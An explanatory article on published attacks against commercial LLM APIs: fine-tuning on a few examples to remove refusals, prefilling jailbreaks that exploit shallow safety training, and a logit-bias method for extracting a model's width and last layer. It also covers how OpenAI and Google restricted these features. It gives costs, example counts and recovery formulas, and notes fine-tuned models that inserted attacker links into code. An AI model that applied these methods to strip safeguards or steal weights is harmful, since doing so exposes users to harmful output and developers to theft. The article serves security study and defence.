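# How AI developers restricted fine-tuning, prefilling and log-probabilities in their APIs after published attacks

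## What the three features do and where safety training leaves gaps

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their large language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Most requests are plain chat, but some developers have also let customers train the model on their own examples (fine-tuning), write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), or see how probable the model rated each word it wrote (log-probabilities). All three features have ordinary commercial uses. From 2023 on, researchers published attacks that used each of them to undo a model's safety training or to extract facts its developer kept secret, and developers later screened, narrowed or withdrew much of what they had offered. It is harder to establish whether the attacks were the reason, and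 each change has to be examined separately.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. At every step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has n tokens, the probability of token i is

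`p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))`

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with these invented logits:

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | 3.0 | 20.09 | 66.5% | −0.41 |
| good | 2.0 | 7.39 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
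| cold | 1.0 | 2.72 | 9.0% | −2.41 |

The system then samples one token, drawing it at random in proportion to these probabilities. Over many runs, "hot" would come up about two times in three. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "hot" rises to 87%.

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". It is 0 for a token that is certain and negative for any other. Two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits (1.00 for "hot" and "good"), so anyone who sees the log-probabilities of several tokens also learns their logits, up to the same added constant.

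The model adds the sampled token to the text, then calculates probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, though it is more convenient to add their log-probabilities, which gives the log-probability of the answer. Prefilling works because the calculation treats the tokens in an answer the same way whether the model sampled them or someone else put them there.

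### What each feature gives the customer

A fine-tuning API lets a customer upload example prompts with the answers the model should give, then serves that customer a version of the model trained on them. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its logits, to make each token of the example answers more probable. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50, though the company is now winding the service down. Customers use fine-tuning to give a model a consistent house style or to make it reliable at one narrow job. OpenAI lists classification, nuanced translation, output in a particular format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. Fine-tuning can also save money, because a trained model needs shorter prompts and a small one can take over a task from a large one.

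With prefilling, the customer writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique. Starting the answer with an opening brace makes Claude go straight to a JSON object, a structured format that programs read, without an introductory sentence that the customer's software would have to remove. A character's name in brackets helps Claude stay in a role during a long conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written after the newest Claude models had stopped accepting prefills, adds other past uses: resuming an interrupted answer, refreshing instructions in a long exchange, and avoiding unnecessary refusals. A customer whose harmless medical question was refused could get past the refusal by starting the answer, but nothing in the technique limits it to harmless questions.

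The second form of prefilling is full-turn prefill. A customer's program normally sends the earlier conversation, including the model's previous answers, with each new request. In full-turn prefill, the program inserts complete answers that the model never gave. "Prefilling" on its own means the partial form, in which the model continues an answer already begun.

Log-probabilities show the customer how likely the model considered each token it wrote. APIs usually return them for the chosen token and a few of the likeliest alternatives; OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five per position. In one of its examples, a model sorts a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into one of four news categories. The model answers "Art", and the log-probabilities show that it gave "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. A publisher could use these figures to file confident cases automatically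 and send doubtful ones to an editor. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes the same practice, with a 90% threshold as an example, and both companies suggest using log-probabilities for autocomplete. OpenAI warns that log-probabilities measure confidence and not correctness, so a model can give 99% probability to a wrong answer.

Logit bias is a companion setting that lets the customer choose a token and a number, which the API adds to the token's logit before the softmax step. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change the token's probability, while −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively forces it. In the soup example, a bias of −100 on "hot" leaves "good" with 73.1% and "cold" with 26.9%. One of OpenAI's examples discourages "pot" in a sentence about making soup, so the model may write "saucepan" instead. Carlini and colleagues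 note that researchers have also used logit bias more heavily, such as to restrict output to a fixed grammar or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without changing the weights.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

A base model, which has had only its initial training, continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers train the model to imitate example refusals, then have it generate its own answers and reward the ones preferred by people or by a model standing in for them. After a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal become very likely and those that begin a compliant answer very unlikely, but the model mostly retains the knowledge it would need to comply.

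In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far into an answer this change extends. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Their main measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. An input that gets a model to answer such a request is a jailbreak. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, opened 96.1% of its replies with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, so the opening words alone had nearly all the effect of safety training.

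They then compared the two versions token by token along harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Training can stop at those first tokens because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still 1. Neither stage of training does much to correct this. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then change course, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would lose it reward.

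Prefilling supplies the start of an answer, where a refusal would normally appear. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the opening tokens of harmful answers, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty. To check whether shallow safety training was the cause, they trained the same model further on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%, with little loss of general usefulness. This is good evidence of the cause, because changing the suspected factor made the effect nearly vanish. However, the researchers ran these tests on small open models that they hosted themselves. They noted that Claude's prefilling interface "can be similarly exploited", but did not test it.

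Fine-tuning bypasses safety training more directly, because it changes the weights that store it. The training penalty for each token is minus its log-probability, which is about 0.7 for a token the model gives a probability of 50% and 6.9 for one it gives 0.1%. A safety-trained model gives harmful openings very low probabilities, so harmful training examples produce their largest corrections on the first tokens, where safety training is weakest. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small harmful dataset, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

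Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. Training the same model on an ordinary set of dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4%, and a set of database queries raised it to 15.4%. The rate barely changed for Gemma, Google's small open model, with either dataset. Screening uploads for harmful content can therefore miss datasets that weaken refusals.

Shallow safety training explains less about fine-tuning attacks than about prefilling. The model with deeper safety training held up better after harmless fine-tuning, but harmful datasets could still break it. A different training rule, which kept the first five tokens of a response close to what the original model would produce, worked better. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6%, against 88.9% under the standard rule, and scores on ordinary tasks were similar. A developer who runs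 the fine-tuning service could adopt such a rule. However, the test covered attacks designed before the defence existed, and an attacker who knew of it might target later tokens.

Later work suggests that the weakness persisted. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) finds that most safety training methods still rely too heavily on the first few tokens, and supports this with its own prefilling experiment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the success of both prefilling and fine-tuning attacks to models learning safety incompletely at later token positions.

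Log-probabilities don't change the model, but they help an attacker search for an input that will jailbreak it. An attacker who sees only the model's text can't tell whether rewording a request helped if the model refuses both versions. Log-probabilities can show that the new wording lowered the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 99%, so the attacker can keep that change and build on it. Whether the model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its response, so their log-probabilities make a convenient score for the search.

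NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks by outsiders who can only query a model into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. It calls the second setting more restrictive but lists working attacks in both, so hiding the scores will probably make attacks slower and more expensive without ending them. Log-probabilities also create a risk unrelated to refusals. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix of weights, so enough exact log-probabilities reveal information about that matrix.

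### What a developer can do about a feature

The restrictions that developers have used come in four kinds, which they can combine:

- Screen its use. For fine-tuning this means data moderation, the automatic screening of uploaded examples before or during training. For the other features a developer can run classifiers over requests and answers, or look for suspicious patterns across many queries. NIST cautions that such detectors are themselves open to attack and may fail in the same places as the model they guard.
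- Limit it to some customers, by verifying identities, vetting organisations, and cutting off those who break the rules.
- Reduce what it returns or accepts. An API can show fewer log-probabilities, add noise to them, cap the number of queries, or refuse to combine log-probabilities with logit bias in one request. Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a plain list of forbidden tokens.
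- Remove it.

Each of these restrictions has a drawback for honest customers. Noise makes confidence thresholds less reliable, vetting keeps out small firms and independent researchers, and customers who can only forbid tokens cannot make a word more likely. Some features are also easier to restrict partially than others. A developer can return five log-probabilities, one, or none. With prefilling, a model either continues the customer's words or does not, so a developer can only screen its use, limit it to certain customers, or remove it.

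A developer can remove a feature by omitting it from new models while leaving it in place on old ones. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for individual settings varies by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", and Anthropic's older models still accepted prefills after its newer ones had stopped. The developer may have dropped the feature because of an attack, because it fitted badly with a new design, or because too few customers used it. Outsiders can't tell which unless the developer gives a reason or the change comes very soon after an attack is published.

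## August to December 2023: a few training examples remove refusals from OpenAI's models

On 22 August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper of its two main chat models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). Customers could already fine-tune its older GPT-3 models, but those were base models, with no safety training for fine-tuning to remove. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks, and that early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens for each pass over the data (an epoch), so three epochs on a 100,000-token file cost $2.40.

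In the post, OpenAI also said it screened training data with its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second filter built on GPT-4, to "preserve the default model's safety features". This screening was part of the service from the first day, so the attacks that followed might explain later changes to it but not its introduction. The post mentioned no safety test of the finished model. By this account, a dataset that passed both filters would produce a working model without any further safety check.

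Three groups of researchers attacked OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service before the end of 2023. Their success rates don't apply to any current product, because OpenAI has since retired the models they used, later researchers found that these early attacks no longer worked, and the company began closing the service in May 2026.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public API, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for comparison, and reported the results in October 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote a test of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so half-hearted or evasive answers didn't count.

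They tried three kinds of training data:

- Openly harmful data: 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. None of the requests appeared in the test.
- Identity-changing data: ten examples with nothing harmful in them, which gave the model a new identity centred on obedience.
- Harmless data: public datasets of the sort that customers really use. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct of questions about images.

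The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7B-Chat before | Llama-2-7B-Chat after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
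| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increases.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses nearly as much as fine-tuning it on a hundred. The researchers put the cost of using ten examples at less than $0.20. This fits OpenAI's price list, under which $0.20 bought 25,000 tokens of training, enough for five epochs on ten examples of 500 tokens each. The identity-changing examples needed more repetition, and after three epochs the rate had reached only 7.3%. But customers could increase the number of epochs, which was the only training setting OpenAI let them control at the time.

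OpenAI's screening stopped none of the 100 openly harmful examples. When the researchers ran the public Moderation API on them, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had made the fine-tuning service's filter much more conservative about flagging data, which seems plausible because wrongly rejecting data annoys paying customers. But OpenAI could have screened for openly harmful data far better with a model it already had, since GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the maximum score for harmfulness. None of the filters that the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged the identity-changing examples.

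The researchers also tested other defences. A developer that runs the training can mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the identity-changing data cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. These are large reductions for a simple measure, but both rates stayed well above their levels before fine-tuning. A developer could also test each finished model before serving it, but the researchers produced one that scored 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% under conditions they chose.

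### The same attack on GPT-4

It was reasonable to hope that GPT-4, a much stronger model, would keep its refusals better after fine-tuning, but few customers could test this. OpenAI's launch post had promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for the autumn, but it arrived as an "experimental access program", according to an application form that a customer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Any idea when gpt-4 fine tuning will be released for everyone?* The form described the programme as a way for OpenAI to learn what customers wanted GPT-4 fine-tuning for.

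The first published attack on GPT-4 was part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, in which outsiders looked for weaknesses in the model with the company's cooperation. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the part of safety training that rewards answers people prefer.) On a test of 59 requests, the success rate rose from 6.8% (4 requests) to 94.9% (56 requests). The four that GPT-4 answered before the attack were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails promoting payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Training on about 30 examples also brought the success rate close to 100%, although more of the answers then included some attempt to dissuade the user.

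Zhan and colleagues put the cost at under $245, including $180 for preparing the data and $63 for training. The training figure is an estimate because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the researchers assumed it was 30 times the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 94.9% figure is approximate because the test was small, a member of the team graded the answers (without knowing which model had written them), and the test requests came from the same pool as the training requests. On 16 more difficult requests, the fine-tuned model answered ten immediately. It answered the other six only after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing them. Ten immediate answers out of 16 is still far too many for a safeguard to allow, but the lower rate suggests that the training worked best on requests similar to the training examples.

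The fine-tuned GPT-4 also kept almost all of its ability. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 82.0% before the attack and 69.0% for the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone could already download an open model and remove its refusals, but an attacker who fine-tuned GPT-4 got a noticeably more capable model.

In December, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported that as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. Fifteen examples were also enough to make the model give slanted answers about a politician. A model trained on 35 examples inserted a link chosen by the attacker into the code it wrote in two out of three tests. Another, trained on ten examples, gave the correct email addresses of at least 10 out of 20 AI researchers, none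 of whom appeared in those examples.

These very small tests show that such models were possible, but not how reliable they would be. In the first two cases, the victims would be the model's own users. Someone who uses a news or coding assistant built on a fine-tuned model asks it for nothing harmful, so refusals would not protect them, and they have no way of knowing what its maker trained it to do.

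### Why so few examples are enough

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, and all three groups undid much of it with a hundred or fewer. Explanations for this were mostly conjecture in 2023. Qi and colleagues inferred from the difference in numbers that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, and Zhan and colleagues thought their fine-tuning had made GPT-4 more compliant in general.

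Several of the measurements fit those guesses. The models answered requests they had never seen in training, so they had learned something broader than the examples. The identity-changing data worked even though it contained no harmful answers, so it can't have taught the model harmful content. The answers used to train GPT-4 came from a weaker model, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, yet GPT-4 remained about as capable as before. In each case the model probably had the relevant knowledge already, and training only changed whether it would use it.

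Fine-tuning may need to change a model only slightly to remove its refusals, as a rough calculation shows. If a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with a compliant phrase 0.1% of the time, the logits of the two openings differ by the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9. Raising the compliant opening by 6.9 relative to the refusal makes the two equally likely, and raising it by 13.8 reverses the original odds. If the model refuses all harmful requests in much the same way, every training example pushes this difference in the same direction, and the effect carries over to other requests. In the ten-example attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training updated the weights just five times.

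The best evidence for this account came a year later, when Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how heavily safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Peter Henderson, who helped to lead both studies, called this "a fundamental reason" why jailbreaking is so easy. But those measurements come from small open models. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 secret, so nobody outside the company could check whether the same thing happened in them, though their similar behaviour makes it likely.

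### Why harmless data weakens refusals too

Harmless data weakened refusals less than harmful data did in the October experiments, but it may be the harder problem, because the customer doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and relies on the original model's safety. If the training has weakened the refusals, the tutor may give students harmful answers that have nothing to do with school. Pelrine and colleagues also warn that a stranger could discover that an innocent company's assistant has lost its safeguards and use it for crime.

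Pelrine and colleagues reported a much higher figure for harmless data than Qi and colleagues did. After training on harmless data alone, GPT-4 responded to 81% of harmful requests, sometimes with simple changes to the prompt. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models, datasets and tests differ. Pelrine and colleagues also tried several harmless datasets and highlighted this result, so it's more likely to be a bad case than a typical one.

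Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned earlier. If the new dataset contains no harmful requests, the model gets no training in refusing them, and the weights behind its refusals can drift. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly every request in a dataset like Alpaca gets a helpful answer, so training on it gradually makes the model more likely to comply.

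The 2023 experiments couldn't separate these explanations. Larger weight changes at each step generally weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals more, as one would expect if the model were forgetting. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 lowered it no further (22.1%). If the only problem were a lack of refusals in the data, one would expect adding them to help more. The researchers suggested another reason for the shortfall: the model had originally learned to refuse partly through RLHF, and imitating examples may be a poor substitute. The later finding that training on dialogue summaries and database queries also weakens Llama's refusals is some evidence for forgetting, since those tasks have little to do with agreeing to what people ask.

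In both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other topics. Qi and colleagues suspected that the safety training had covered these topics less thoroughly, or that the imbalance came from the text used in initial training, but they couldn't check because they had no access to either set of data. If the safety training was the cause, a developer could strengthen it on the weaker topics before offering a model for fine-tuning.

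*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* links the loss of guardrails to how closely a customer's data resembles the data used in the original safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuning also makes safety measurements less consistent, so a difference of a few percentage points in any of these experiments is weak evidence. The effect has persisted. In September 2026, Mackey-Laws (2026), in *Researchers get AI 'drunk' to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, reported research led by the University of New South Wales in which fine-tuning on drunken text made models more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions.

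Even a perfect filter for harmful examples would have let the Alpaca and Dolly datasets through, so a developer has to change how it trains the model or test the fine-tuned model to prevent or detect accidental damage.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand and what changed

Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results before publication. They mention continuing discussions about making fine-tuning safer and warn that OpenAI might introduce defences that weren't in place during their experiments, but they don't quote a reply from OpenAI or report any change it made. Relations seem to have been friendly. OpenAI had given the team credits to pay for API use, and according to Princeton Engineering, an OpenAI grant later helped fund the 2024 study of shallow safety training.

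Zhan and colleagues also disclosed their findings, and theirs is the only one of the three accounts to record a response. OpenAI "implemented a set of mitigations", and when they ran their method again, OpenAI filtered certain harmful prompts. This made the attack more difficult, but the researchers' own training examples still got through.

This is fairly strong evidence that published research, or at least research awaiting publication, changed the service. The researchers reported a weakness, OpenAI acted, and the researchers then observed the difference. It is less clear which attack prompted the change. OpenAI had heard from Qi and colleagues by October, and it may have been responding to both teams or finishing work it had already planned. The account also comes from the researchers themselves and doesn't describe the new filter in detail. Pelrine and colleagues' summary of their December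 findings doesn't mention a disclosure to OpenAI or a reply.

In a January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), the October team argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A proposed US licensing scheme would require tests before a model's release, but the team's paper had argued that testing the original model gives little information about a version that a customer has retrained. The team also thought it unclear who, if anyone, would be liable when a customer removes a safeguard and someone comes to harm.

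The comparison with open models is fair for the attacks, since ten examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and substantially weakened Llama 2's. It is weaker for remedies, as the researchers acknowledged. Meta couldn't recall downloaded copies of Llama 2, but OpenAI kept every fine-tuned model on its own servers, where it could improve the filter, add refusals to the training data, or stop serving a model.

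OpenAI kept fine-tuning available. By April 2024 customers had used it to train "hundreds of thousands of models", according to a company figure reported by InfoQ (2024). When OpenAI later opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models. Its August 2023 post had not mentioned such tests, which Qi and colleagues recommended two months later. The timing is consistent with their work having some influence, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to start testing the hundreds of thousands of custom models it hosted.

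## March 2024: log-probabilities reveal part of a model, and OpenAI and Google change their APIs

In December 2023, Carlini and colleagues privately warned OpenAI, Google and several other companies that a customer could calculate some of a model's weights by combining log-probabilities with logit bias. They published the attack on 11 March 2024, about a week after OpenAI had changed its API to hinder it.

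This attack threatens trade secrets and doesn't affect a model's refusals. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 didn't disclose the model's size or architecture, and Google withheld the same facts about PaLM 2, its main language model at the time. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the secrecy, since an attacker who knows more about a model can attack it more easily.

### How logits reveal a model's width

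The matrix that turns a model's internal list of numbers into logits is its last layer, and the length of the list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Wider models usually have more weights in total, so the width is a good clue to a model's size. If the width is h and the vocabulary has n tokens, the matrix W has n rows and h columns, and

`logits = W × internal list`

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so they produce 32,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, and the logits can't all vary independently.

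A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows the consequence. Suppose its internal list is (a, b), and its weights turn this into a logit of a for "hot", b for "good", a + b for "cold" and a − b for "salty". Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Internal list (hidden) | hot | good | cold | salty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
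| 3 | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the third row is twice the first plus three times the second. Every further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two rows. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the model's width.

The same holds for a real model. An attacker sends many random prompts and records the logits for each. The rank rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stops, because every set of logits is a mixture of the same h columns of W. The rank could stop below h if the internal lists never varied in some direction, but Carlini and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, and they didn't see it in the larger models they tested.

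Computers round numbers, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much the data vary in each of a series of independent directions. The real directions give large values, while rounding errors give tiny ones, so the values drop suddenly at the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimate was exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model makes almost no use of the other 11 dimensions.

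The decomposition also gives the attacker the weights in W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. More queries can't fully undo this multiplication, because models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. This would happen if a developer transformed the earlier layers of a model and applied the reverse transformation to the last one.

### How logit bias recovers a hidden logit

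All of this requires complete sets of logits, which no commercial API known to the researchers provided. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But a customer could use logit bias to push any other token into the top five, then subtract the effect of the bias.

Let R be the token the model rates likeliest, which serves as a reference, and let i be a token whose logit the API doesn't show. The customer adds a bias B to the logit of token i. If S is the total by which softmax divides, the API returns these two log-probabilities:

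`y_R = z_R − log S`

`y_i = z_i + B − log S`

The customer doesn't know S, since it depends on every logit in the vocabulary. But it is the same in both lines and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

`y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B`

`z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B`

The customer knows everything on the right of the last line. Suppose z_R = 5, z_i = 1 and B = 10. The bias raises the logit of token i from 1 to 11. If the other tokens are negligible, log S is about 11.002, and the API returns log-probabilities of −6.002 for R and −0.002 for i. The difference is −6, and adding the bias of 10 gives 4, which is 5 − 1. In the conference version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues print the formula with the sign of B reversed, which would give −16 here.

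The customer learns each logit only relative to that of R, which is enough for the attack.

Each response gives five log-probabilities, but one must serve as the reference, so each request reveals four logits. Getting the logits for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. An attacker who only wants the model's width, h, needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens on each of slightly more than h prompts. For a width of 2,048, that comes to about a million requests. Each request involves only a few tokens, and APIs charge by the token, which keeps the cost down.

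### What the researchers took from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before extracting any weights. They tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024. Two of them, ada and babbage, were small GPT-3 models, and a third, babbage-002, was a later replacement. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for single instructions and one for chat.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
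| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (chat) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, but publishing the others did no harm because those models were being retired. The researchers extracted the entire last layer of ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. The extracted matrix was scrambled, but once they aligned it with the real one, the two were almost identical. They chose not to extract the last layer of the other three models, to keep the weights secure. The paper's abstract estimates that this would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that figure is for the instruction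 version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

The researchers list GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as vulnerable because the APIs offered the features required for the attack. This is a reasonable inference, since the method relies on a structure that nearly all language models share, but they didn't demonstrate it. They had no permission to attack GPT-4, and they report no extraction from a Google model.

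Carlini and colleagues also extracted only a small part of each model. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, a last layer of 32,000 by 4,096 contains about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. They note that the method fails if there is even one step that is not a simple multiplication, and the earlier layers contain such steps. They knew of no way to extract a second layer, and nobody could run ada with what they had extracted.

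The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences, though the stolen layer might make other attacks easier or show whether a company's fine-tuning service changes the last layer of its models. They also used a variant of the same measurement to find which of two common methods ada and babbage use to rescale their internal numbers, a detail companies don't usually publish. Their main point was that such theft was possible. Earlier attacks that copied weights exactly had worked only on small networks of a simpler kind, and this attack was the first to take precise information from a language model in commercial use.

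### A second team finds the same weakness

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, reached nearly the same result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI's change, they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they said cost under $1,000. OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. The researchers therefore had to work out which answers belonged together before combining them.

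The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width at 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty measurements can only make the rank look too high. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the gap. From the width, they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active weights, like most known models that wide, but said the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its weights for each token.

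The figure of 4,096 is less certain than the widths in the table. OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and the argument that the width should be a power of two is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. The measurement is still good evidence that the leak was real and that others could find it. One reason Carlini and colleagues gave for publishing was that criminals could discover the same weakness whether or not researchers wrote about it.

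Part of the attack had been public since November 2023, when Morris, Zhao and colleagues described in *Language Model Inversion* how to recover hidden probabilities by finding the bias at which each token became the model's first choice. They wanted the probabilities so they could reconstruct prompts that a model's operator had hidden. Their method didn't need log-probabilities, but it took many more requests than methods that used them.

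### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues had thought of the basic attack in 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December. After the standard 90 days that security researchers allow for a fix, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

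OpenAI's customers noticed the change independently. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer whose code had stopped working first suspected that logit bias was broken, then found that it still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. The customer dated the change to 3 March. A second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, puts it at about 4 March and mentions that customers could now see the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five.

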